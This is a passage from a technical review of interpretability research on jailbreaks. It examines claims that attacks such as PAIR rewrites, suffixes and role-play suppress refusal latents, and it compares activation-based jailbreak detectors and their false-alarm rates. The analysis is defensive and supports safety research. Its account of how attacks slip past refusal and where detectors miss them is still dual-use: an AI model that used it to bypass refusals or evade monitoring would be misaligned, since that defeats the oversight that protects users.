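Ameisen and colleagues compute edges for a particular prompt and include the effects that attention carries from one token to another. Swain and Dutta use only the fixed part of each edge, through which a latent can affect others only on the same token. Because they average activations over the prompt first, they count a story latent that is active on the opening words as suppressing a latent on the request, even though the fixed part doesn't connect different tokens. Their measure also misses any suppression through attention. In addition, interference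 gives some pairs of latents a large fixed edge even if they are never active together. Counting only active suppressors removes some of this interference.

### A score for suppressed latents

Safety criticality measures how much refusal depends on a latent. Swain and Dutta set the latent to zero on refused prompts where it is active and count how often the model then complies:

$$\text{SC}(f) = \frac{\text{refusals that become compliance}}{\text{prompts tried}}$$

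Their score, counterfactual activation potential (CAP), multiplies all three quantities. They first average alignment and suppression over the refused prompts, then express each as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for latents with non-zero criticality:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \text{SC}(f)$$

One latent in Qwen3 8B is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean for alignment and 1.08 above the mean for suppression. Zeroing it reversed 53.8% of refusals. Its score is the product of these three values, $1.25 \times 1.08 \times 0.538 = 0.726$.

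The product of alignment, suppression and criticality can be high when two of them are negative, although it is supposed to be high only when all three are high. One latent in Gemma 3 4B has below-average alignment and suppression (−0.719 and −0.684) and a criticality of 0.717, which gives a score of 0.353. The three Gemma 3 latents that lost the most activation in the jailbreak comparison also have below-average alignment and suppression, so their high scores don't show that the prompts drove them strongly while other latents suppressed them.

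### Finding latents that refusals depend on

Zeroing every latent in turn would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first filter them by activation. They multiply each latent's average activation by the number of prompts on which it is active, separately for refused and harmless prompts. They keep latents that are active on at least 10 refused prompts and whose product is at least 1.5 times as large for refused prompts as for harmless ones. They then rank these latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by the activations' typical spread, and keep the top 50. In Qwen3 8B, these steps reduced 35,831 latents to 1,080 and then to 50 in less than a minute.

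The filter can find latents that a jailbreak might turn off, since they are active when the model refuses, but it cannot find a latent that other latents suppress on every prompt.

The table shows what happened when Swain and Dutta zeroed each candidate on up to 100 refused prompts.

| Model | Training | Candidates that reversed at least one refusal | Highest share of refusals reversed by one latent |
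|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | base | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | base | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | chat | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | chat | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | chat | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |

Requiring only one reversal is a weak test, because pairs of automatic judges disagreed on 3.5% to 6.4% of the labels for successful jailbreaks. The highest reversal rates are far above those disagreement rates, and a separate search on HarmBench found many of the same latents. But Swain and Dutta don't report ablating random latents for comparison, or explain why one latent matters so much when Prakash and colleagues found refusal latents that take over from one another.

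The position of the candidates suggests one explanation. In Qwen3 8B, they are all in the last seven of the 36 layers, and 52% are in the last layer. A latent in the last layer cannot feed any later latent, so it affects only the choice of the next token. Zeroing it may remove the wording of a refusal without changing the computation that led to the refusal. The printed answers from Qwen3 8B also raise doubts about what counts as compliance, because after the ablation the model mostly elaborates on the request in the user's voice instead of answering it.

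The results for the two base models are even harder to interpret because they have had no refusal training. Gemma 2 2B's "refusals" are often text that drifts off topic. In one example, the model continued a ransomware request with text about one criminal operation before the ablation and about another afterwards. Swain and Dutta say they chose their examples to show the largest differences.

### Suppression under PAIR

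Swain and Dutta used PAIR to test whether jailbreaks suppress these latents. For each latent, they took refused prompts on which it was most active and had another model rewrite them as fiction, technical documentation or teaching material until the target model complied. They then compared the latent's activation and suppression strength on the original and rewritten prompts.

One Qwen3 8B latent fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression acting on it rose 3.3 times. The largest fall in a chat model was in Qwen3 1.7B, where a latent dropped from 59.6 to 11.9 as the suppression acting on it quadrupled. The table shows how many of the ten latents tested in each model had each outcome.

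| Model | Fell, more suppression | Fell, less suppression | Rose, less suppression | Rose, more suppression | Unchanged, more suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B (base) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In the chat models, activation and suppression moved in opposite directions for 27 of 30 latents, as the proposal predicts. In Gemma 2 2B, suppression rose at least threefold for all ten latents, but only three became less active. Swain and Dutta attribute some of the increases in activation to longer, more structured prompts, which activate latents for document structure in a base model. If so, more elaborate text may also raise the suppression measure for reasons unrelated to safety.

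The most critical latent in Gemma 3 4B, whose removal reversed 82.5% of refusals, became 16% more active under attack. The model complied even though the latent's suppression of other latents fell only slightly. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without making a latent less active, even when the model relies on that latent to refuse the plain request. Four of the ten latents in Qwen3 8B also became more active, by 8% to 16%.

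The choice of prompts could produce some of the predicted pattern by itself. The prompts that activate a latent most are likely to be those on which it gets unusually strong input and unusually little suppression. Almost any rewrite would then tend to lower the activation and raise the suppression, even if the model still refused. The failed rewrites, 321 of the 503 attempts for Gemma 2 2B, would be a natural control. If suppression rose as much in these as in the successful rewrites, the rise would not explain the successes.

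The comparison also omits the four latents with the highest CAP scores in Gemma 3 4B and three of the top four in Qwen3 1.7B. The claim that jailbreaks suppress the highest-scoring latents is therefore untested on the latents for which it should be strongest.

### Amplifying and undoing the suppression

Swain and Dutta ran a more direct experiment without changing the prompt. On refused prompts, they multiplied the activations of a latent's suppressors from the last input token onwards and measured both the latent's activation and the model's answer.

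| Intervention | Change in the latent's activation | Share of refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.00 |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 0.09 |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 0.18 |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 0.29 |
| Random active latents × 8 | −6% | 0.05 |

This is the best evidence for the proposal, since the suppressors had far more effect than random latents from the same layers. But amplifying the suppressors could also affect the answer without acting through the target latent. Repeating the experiment with that latent fixed at its original activation would show how much of the effect passes through it.

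PAIR increased suppression of the most affected latents in the chat models by a factor of about two to four, but amplifying suppressors by these amounts reversed only 9% to 18% of refusals. A real attack may suppress several critical latents at once, or it may depend mainly on something else.

Undoing the suppression had little effect on refusal. For Gemma 2 2B, resetting one latent to its activation on the original prompt restored refusal in only 27 of 182 successful rewrites (14.8%). Reducing the suppressors' activations on jailbroken prompts raised the target latent's activation but did not reliably restore refusal either.

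Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several latents together. For example, a model might refuse only when four latents contribute a total of at least 10, with each normally contributing 3. Removing one leaves 9, so the model complies. If a jailbreak removes all four, restoring one gives only 3, and the model still complies. The small shared core and long tail of refusal latents that Joad and colleagues describe in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* would fit this account. But the same asymmetry between removing and restoring a latent would also appear if the jailbreak had also weakened recognition of harm or strengthened a tendency to continue the text, because the restored latent could not correct either change.

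The 14.8% may also underestimate what restoring a latent can do. Only three of the ten latents had become less active on the rewritten prompts. Of the other seven, three had been at zero on the original prompts, one had not changed, and three had risen. If the reset used these prompt averages, it raised only the three latents that had fallen, whose reversal rates were 10%, 20% and 25%. The latent with the highest rate, 30%, had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, so the reset would have lowered it.

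### Comparisons with other measures

Swain and Dutta also tested whether the parts of the CAP score help distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Input | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| Activations of all active latents | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| CAP terms for the 50 candidates | 0.788 | 0.719 |

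A classifier that used only the activations of the same 50 candidates reached 0.657 on Gemma 2 2B, so the choice of latents doesn't explain the improvement. Encoder alignment may explain much of the improvement, since it had the largest weights in the classifier. Unlike an activation, alignment keeps information about a latent below its threshold. A classifier trained on alignment alone would show whether suppression adds anything. The Qwen results for the other two methods are strange, because a trained classifier that learned nothing useful should score near 0.5, not 0.421. None of these tests included jailbroken prompts.

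For Qwen3 8B, Swain and Dutta also compared CAP with a ranking by how closely each latent's decoder matches the refusal direction. Of the ten latents tested under PAIR, six had become less active. The top five by CAP included four of these, and the top five by decoder match included one. Choosing five at random would give three on average, so CAP did only slightly better than chance. Reversing the decoder ranking would have given five out of five, but they point out that one would need to know in advance which way to rank.

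### Held down or no longer driven?

The central difficulty is that encoder alignment does not measure drive separately from suppression. The residual stream already contains whatever the suppressors added to it. For a single token, let $D_f$ be the input to latent $f$ from everything except its suppressors. Then

$$\alpha_f = D_f - \gamma_f$$

On a single token, $\alpha_f$ is the latent's total input, so an inactive latent has low alignment whether $D_f$ is small or $\gamma_f$ is large. Swain and Dutta call a latent suppressed if its alignment is positive and its suppressors are active. An inactive latent can meet this definition on a single token only if its total input is between zero and the threshold. Averaging over tokens can make a latent seem both driven and inactive, but it may have been driven on some tokens and inactive on others.

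In principle, one could tell the two explanations apart by adding the suppression back, which gives $D_f = \alpha_f + \gamma_f$, and comparing $D_f$ between the plain and jailbroken prompts. If the jailbreak only suppresses the latent, $D_f$ should stay the same. Swain and Dutta report how suppression changes in their matched pairs, but not how alignment changes.

Without that figure, we can't tell whether even a large relative rise in suppression explains much of a latent's fall. The Qwen3 8B latent that fell from 44.1 to 19.9 lost 24.2. If its suppression was $\gamma_0$ on the plain prompt and rose to 3.3 times that, the increase was $2.3\,\gamma_0$. If we treat the average activation as the latent's average input, this increase accounts for the whole fall only if $\gamma_0$ was about 10.5. If $\gamma_0$ was 2, it accounts for 4.6, or about a fifth, and the rest of the fall came from weaker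 input to the latent.

Loss of input is plausible because PAIR rewords the request. It could also occur under a suffix attack, if the suffix stops information about harm from reaching the refusal latents. Yeo and colleagues' suffix results would fit this. Switching off the suppressors on the jailbroken prompt would show how much of the latent's fall they cause. Swain and Dutta report that the latent rises when they weaken the suppressors, but not by how much.

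The measurements also cover different tokens. Alignment, suppression and the changes under PAIR are averages over the prompt, while the ablations apply from the last input token onwards. One latent in Gemma 2 2B had zero activation on both versions of the prompt, yet zeroing it reversed 82.4% of refusals, so it must act during the answer. Suppression can explain a jailbreak only if it occurs on the tokens where the latent affects refusal.

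A separate transcoder study found no link between suppressed latents and successful attacks. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 Chat 7B. The number of latents that fell to less than half their activation correlated with success at −0.127 ($p = 0.503$), while a measure of change along paths through the network correlated with it at 0.461 ($p = 0.010$). Ablating the top three latents stopped none of the four successful attacks. With only four successes, this is weak evidence against suppression. Wagle and colleagues also paired each attack with a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and latents needed for refusal would normally be inactive on such requests.

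## What each pattern means for detection

A detector that reads activations can flag a prompt before the model answers it. Which latents it should read depends on how the jailbreak works.

### Three detectors on the same prompts

A harm detector flags a prompt if a harm latent is high on the request tokens. A mismatch detector also requires the refusal latent to be low on the assistant-start tokens. A framing detector uses only a framing latent and flags the prompt if it is high. The table applies all three to invented activations. A harm latent counts as high above 4, a refusal latent as low below 2, and a framing latent as high above 5.

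| Invented prompt | Harm latent | Refusal latent | Framing latent | Harm detector | Mismatch detector | Framing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | flags | | |
| Suffix attack, harm recognised | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | flags | flags | |
| Role-play attack, harm recognised | 6.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | flags | flags | flags |
| Role-play attack, recognition weakened | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | | | flags |
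| Persuasive rewrite, recognition weakened | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | | | |
| Harmless crime story | 6.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | flags | flags | flags |
| Harmless story about a cook | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | | | flags |
| Question about pancakes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | | | |

The harm detector and the mismatch detector catch the same two attacks. The mismatch detector adds a second condition to the harm detector's, so it can never catch a jailbreak that the harm detector misses. The mismatch detector's advantage is that it does not flag the plain harmful request, which the model refuses anyway. It can also miss jailbreaks that the harm detector would catch, because Swain and Dutta found that some refusal latents became more active under successful attacks.

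The framing detector catches a role-play attack that the other two miss, but it also flags the story about a cook. None of the three catches the persuasive rewrite.

All three flag the crime story, in which a detective might investigate a poisoning. The story's words activate the harm latent, its form activates the framing latent, and the refusal latent is low because the model should answer. The story's activations nearly match those of the role-play attack with recognised harm. A harm threshold between 6.0 and 6.5 would separate the two in this table, but a slightly more violent story would cross it.

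Telling a jailbreak from a harmless prompt on the same topic requires a latent for what the user wants to obtain. Lindsey and colleagues distinguished latents for making a bomb from latents for bombs in general in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that such latents exist. A crime story about a bomb should activate the general latents more than the ones for making a bomb, although nobody seems to have tested this.

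### Finding the request tokens

In a matched pair, the researcher knows which tokens belong to the harmful request. This information isn't available in deployment, so the simplest harm detector takes the latent's maximum over the whole user message. A suffix attack cannot lower this maximum, but an attack that puts text before the request or rewrites it can.

Taking the maximum causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens triggers an alarm with probability

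$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for a 100-token prompt and 9.5% for a 1,000-token prompt. Real tokens are not independent, but a detector still needs to be tested on harmless prompts of the same length as the attacks.

### A detector built on persistent harm signals

The detector that Yin and colleagues published in June 2026 is the most similar to the harm detector, but it does not use SAE latents. It relies on their finding that some attention heads keep contributing to the refusal direction even when an attack succeeds.

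For each component $j$ of the model, they project its output at the end of the instruction onto the refusal direction, which gives a score $s_j$. They express this score relative to its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on harmless prompts, and average the $m$ highest results:

$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{top } m}\frac{s_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The detector flags the prompt if $Z$ exceeds a threshold. It uses only components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 30%. Both $m$ and the threshold are chosen on a validation set, and no network needs training.

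Averaging only the highest scores should leave out heads that an attack has suppressed. This works best when $m$ is much smaller than the number of candidates, which Yin and colleagues say is typical. For Gemma 2 27B, $m$ is 38 out of 952 candidates. For Llama 3 8B, it is 875 out of 1,055, so the detector averages most of the candidates, whether or not the attack affected them.

They tested the detector on 10 datasets and reported macro-F1. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for harmless prompts. On a dataset that is half harmful, flagging every prompt gives a macro-F1 of 0.33. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals, which count as alarms, and with WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful prompts.

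| Model | All datasets, refusals | All datasets, detector | WildJailbreak, refusals | WildJailbreak, detector | ToxicChat, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.515 | 0.886 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.552 | 0.854 | 0.437 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.804 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.483 | 0.907 | 0.666 |
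| WildGuard | | 0.880 | | 0.978 | 0.707 |

The detector identifies harmful prompts much better than the Gemma and Qwen models' refusals do, so these models' activations contain information about harm that does not lead to a refusal. With Llama 3, the detector scores slightly higher than WildGuard overall. The overall score weights datasets by size, and about 39% of the prompts come from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks. On WildJailbreak, WildGuard does better than the detector with any of the models.

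The real conversations in ToxicChat are probably the closest to what a deployed model receives. The detector scores much lower on them for most models, and for Gemma 2 27B it is barely better than the model's own refusals, which score 0.423.

Yin and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that were chosen to be difficult. The detector wrongly flagged 58.2% of them, and the model itself refused 67.1%. The detector should flag a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, but it may still flag harmless prompts like the crime story.

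Some of the detector's success may come from recognising the attack, since the persistent heads also respond to attack templates. But in one role-play prompt asking for a copyrighted film script, the detector was responding partly to the request itself. Yin and colleagues traced its score to individual words in that prompt. Words naming the film and the script raised the score in all three models they show, while words setting the scene raised it in some places and lowered it in others.

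### A probe that predicts compliance

Yeo and colleagues trained two probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The dense probe used whole activations, and the sparse probe used only the refusal latents they had found in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested both probes on other plain harmful prompts and on adversarial harmful prompts that the model complied with. On the adversarial prompts, the sparse probe scored 0.85 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, while the dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03.

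In this test, a jailbroken prompt counts as correctly classified if the probe calls it *harmless*, so these scores are not evidence that refusal latents detect jailbreaks better. Yeo and colleagues tested whether a probe could extract the refusal signal, which is low when the model complies. They write that a dense probe that extracted this signal should label the adversarial prompts harmless.

The random baseline's scores confirm this. For Gemma, the baseline scored 0 on plain harmful prompts and 1.0 on jailbroken ones. It most likely called everything harmless, because if "harmful" were the correct answer for both groups, these scores would mean that it missed every plain request and caught every jailbroken one. For Llama, the baseline scored 0.99 and 0.01, as it would if it called almost everything harmful. The table converts all the scores into the share of prompts that each probe flagged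 as harmful.

| Model and probe | Score, plain harmful | Score, jailbroken | Plain flagged as harmful | Jailbroken flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma, sparse | 0.88 | 0.85 | 88% | 15% |
| Gemma, random | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97% | 97% |
| Llama, sparse | 0.83 | 0.66 | 83% | 34% |
| Llama, random | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

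As a jailbreak detector, the sparse probe would miss 85% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 66% of those on Llama. The dense probe scored 0.03 on Llama, so it still flagged about 97% of the jailbroken prompts as harmful.

The dense probe may not be a good detector. Its results on Llama are almost the same as those of the random baseline, which flags nearly everything. The paper's test included no harmless prompts with adversarial wording, although WildJailbreak contains them. The probe may have detected the harm in the jailbroken prompts, or it may flag any long and unusual prompt. Running it on the harmless adversarial prompts would show which.

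The sparse probe is better understood as a predictor of compliance, but the test is incomplete even for that purpose because it left out adversarial prompts that the model refused. A probe that labelled all adversarial wording harmless would have scored perfectly on the jailbroken prompts. The refusal latents fell much less under failed attacks than under successful ones, so the sparse probe would probably distinguish the two to some extent. Swain and Dutta tested their classifier on refused prompts but not on jailbreaks, so their results don't fill this gap.

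Combining the two probes would give a mismatch detector that flags a prompt when the dense probe classifies it as harmful but the sparse probe classifies it as harmless, predicting compliance. Yeo and colleagues did not test this combination, but their scores bound its detection rate. On Llama, the dense probe flags 97% of jailbroken prompts and the sparse probe classifies 66% as harmless, so the detector would flag at least $0.97 + 0.66 - 1 = 63\%$ of them and at most 66%. On Gemma, the range is 33% to 48%. The detector would flag at most 17% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 12% on Gemma. Its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts is unknown.

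### Detecting unusual framing

Farzam and colleagues built a framing detector, FrameShield, from their dense framing vectors. They describe the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts by the mean $\mu$ and covariance of their vectors. For a new prompt, they subtract the mean from its framing vector $v_F$ and rescale the result with a matrix $W$, so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction. They then discard the directions that explain 80% of the original variation among harmless prompts and measure what is left:

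$$z = W(v_F-\mu), \qquad s = \|z-PP^{\top}z\|_2^2$$

Here $P$ selects the discarded directions. A high score $s$ means the framing differs from the average in ways that harmless prompts rarely do. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of harmless prompts should trigger a false alarm if their framing vectors are roughly normally distributed.

The FrameShield paper compares its detector with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, on the paper's own set of prompts with controlled goals and framings. One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses the layer that best separates harmful from harmless calibration prompts. Each table cell gives accuracy, then F1.

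| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

FrameShield has the higher accuracy in most cases, but its F1 is sometimes lower than JBShield's. Farzam and colleagues do not give false-alarm rates in this comparison, but one can estimate them. Let $E$ be the share of all test prompts that the detector gets wrong and $C$ the share that are jailbreaks it catches. Then

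$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C+E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

With Llama 2's last layer, $E$ is 0.42 and $F_1$ is 0.70, which gives a $C$ of 0.49. The detector was right on 58% of prompts, and subtracting $C$ leaves only about 9% of the test prompts that were harmless and correctly passed. The same calculation for the selected layer gives about 42%. If both versions had the same test set, at least 42% of it was harmless, and the last-layer version flagged more than 70% of those prompts. That is far above the planned rate of 5%, perhaps because the framing vectors were far from normally distributed or because the reference prompts differed from the test prompts.

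A second comparison used the existing set of jailbreak prompts from which Farzam and colleagues had built their own. On Mistral 7B, FrameShield had an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.64, while JBShield had 0.88 for both. By the same algebra, jailbreaks made up at most about 15% of FrameShield's test prompts but at least about 44% of JBShield's. If so, the two methods were tested on different mixtures of prompts, and FrameShield's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better.

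A framing detector also depends on which harmless prompts define normal framing. If those prompts include few stories, the detector will flag the crime story. Adding crime stories would reduce these false alarms, but a jailbreak set in a similar story would then look normal too.

### Sparse latents and raw activations on new datasets

A detector may do well on prompts from familiar datasets and poorly on prompts from new ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes for a user, such as an email. For each dataset, Fomin trained a classifier on all the others and tested it on the one left out.

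With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets it was not trained on. A classifier on SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.838 on unseen datasets. The raw activations came from layer 31 and the latents from layer 27, but raw activations still did better when both came from layer 27, with an accuracy of 82.3% compared with 74.5% for the latents.

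The disadvantage of the latents is mostly in prompt injection. The table gives accuracy in per cent on some of the unseen datasets.

| Unseen dataset | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 63.1 | 26.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| Multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8 | 41.9 |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 90.8 | 92.9 |
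| HarmBench (plain harmful requests) | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Enron emails (harmless) | 82.6 | 85.7 |

Without BIPIA, which supplies 15,000 of the prompts, the overall gap in accuracy would shrink from 7.3 points to a little over 2. On jailbreaks, the latents do slightly better on WildJailbreak and much worse on the multilingual set. Flagging every WildJailbreak prompt would have been more accurate than either method, because 90.5% of them are harmful.

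That imbalance may also affect Yin and colleagues' results. They describe all their datasets as half harmful, but they list 2,210 WildJailbreak prompts, the same number as Fomin. If they used the same prompts, only about 210 were harmless.

Latents sometimes work better than raw activations. On Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using latents was 76.2% accurate on unseen datasets, compared with 68.3% for one using raw activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, raw activations led by less than 2 points at the same layer. In all these tests, the classifier could use every latent in the dictionary, so the results may not apply to a detector that reads only a few tested harm latents.

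To find latents that act as shortcuts for recognising a dataset, Fomin compared each latent's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the latent keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 in Llama and 22 in Gemma lost at least half their weight when one particular dataset was left out. This resembles the problem with fixed template wording. But removing the 14 Llama latents changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so these shortcuts alone don't explain the poor results on new datasets.

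The choice of token also affected accuracy. On Llama, reading the last token before the answer instead of the end of the user's message raised accuracy from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench and from 78.6% to 85.7% on WildJailbreak. On a set of email injections, the same change lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 29.1%. A detector for several kinds of attack may need to read more than one position.

### When jailbreaks are rare

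Most of these tests use datasets in which a large share of the prompts are harmful. In ordinary use, jailbreaks are probably much rarer, and false alarms can then outnumber correct ones even if the detector is accurate. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, $d$ the share of jailbreaks detected and $f$ the false-alarm rate on other prompts, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

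$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the detector catches 90% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 prompts. Only about 8% of the 1,089 alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

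The next table applies the same base rate to Fomin's results for jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard are separate models that classify the text of a prompt.

| Detector | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, lower threshold | 71.2% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Activation probe, higher threshold | 59.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 48.5% | 0.4% | 10.8% |
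| LlamaGuard | 28.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

PromptGuard 2 catches fewer jailbreaks than the activation probe, but a far larger share of its alarms are correct. FrameShield's planned false-alarm rate of 5% would limit its precision to about 2%, even if it caught every jailbreak.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the model. At the lower threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of prompts in one dataset of harmless instructions but 17.4% of the Enron emails. A service for novelists would receive many more crime stories than a service for accountants, so a threshold that works for one could be useless for the other. These rates come from fixed datasets, and attackers may adapt their prompts once they know what a detector measures.

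Low precision matters less if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 1,089 flagged prompts, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 81 jailbreaks and 10 harmless prompts would remain. Precision would rise to 89%, but the two checks together would miss 19 jailbreaks instead of 10. Activation probes add little enough computation to serve as the first check, because the model computes the activations anyway. Work on deployed safeguards also uses them, including *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents jailbreak defences for production use.

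Two detectors that read the same latents would not make independent mistakes, since a crime story that activates the harm latent would mislead both. A second check that reads the model's answer would use different information. A request for a detective scene and a request for usable instructions can produce similar activations in the harm and framing latents, but the model's answers to them are much easier to tell apart.
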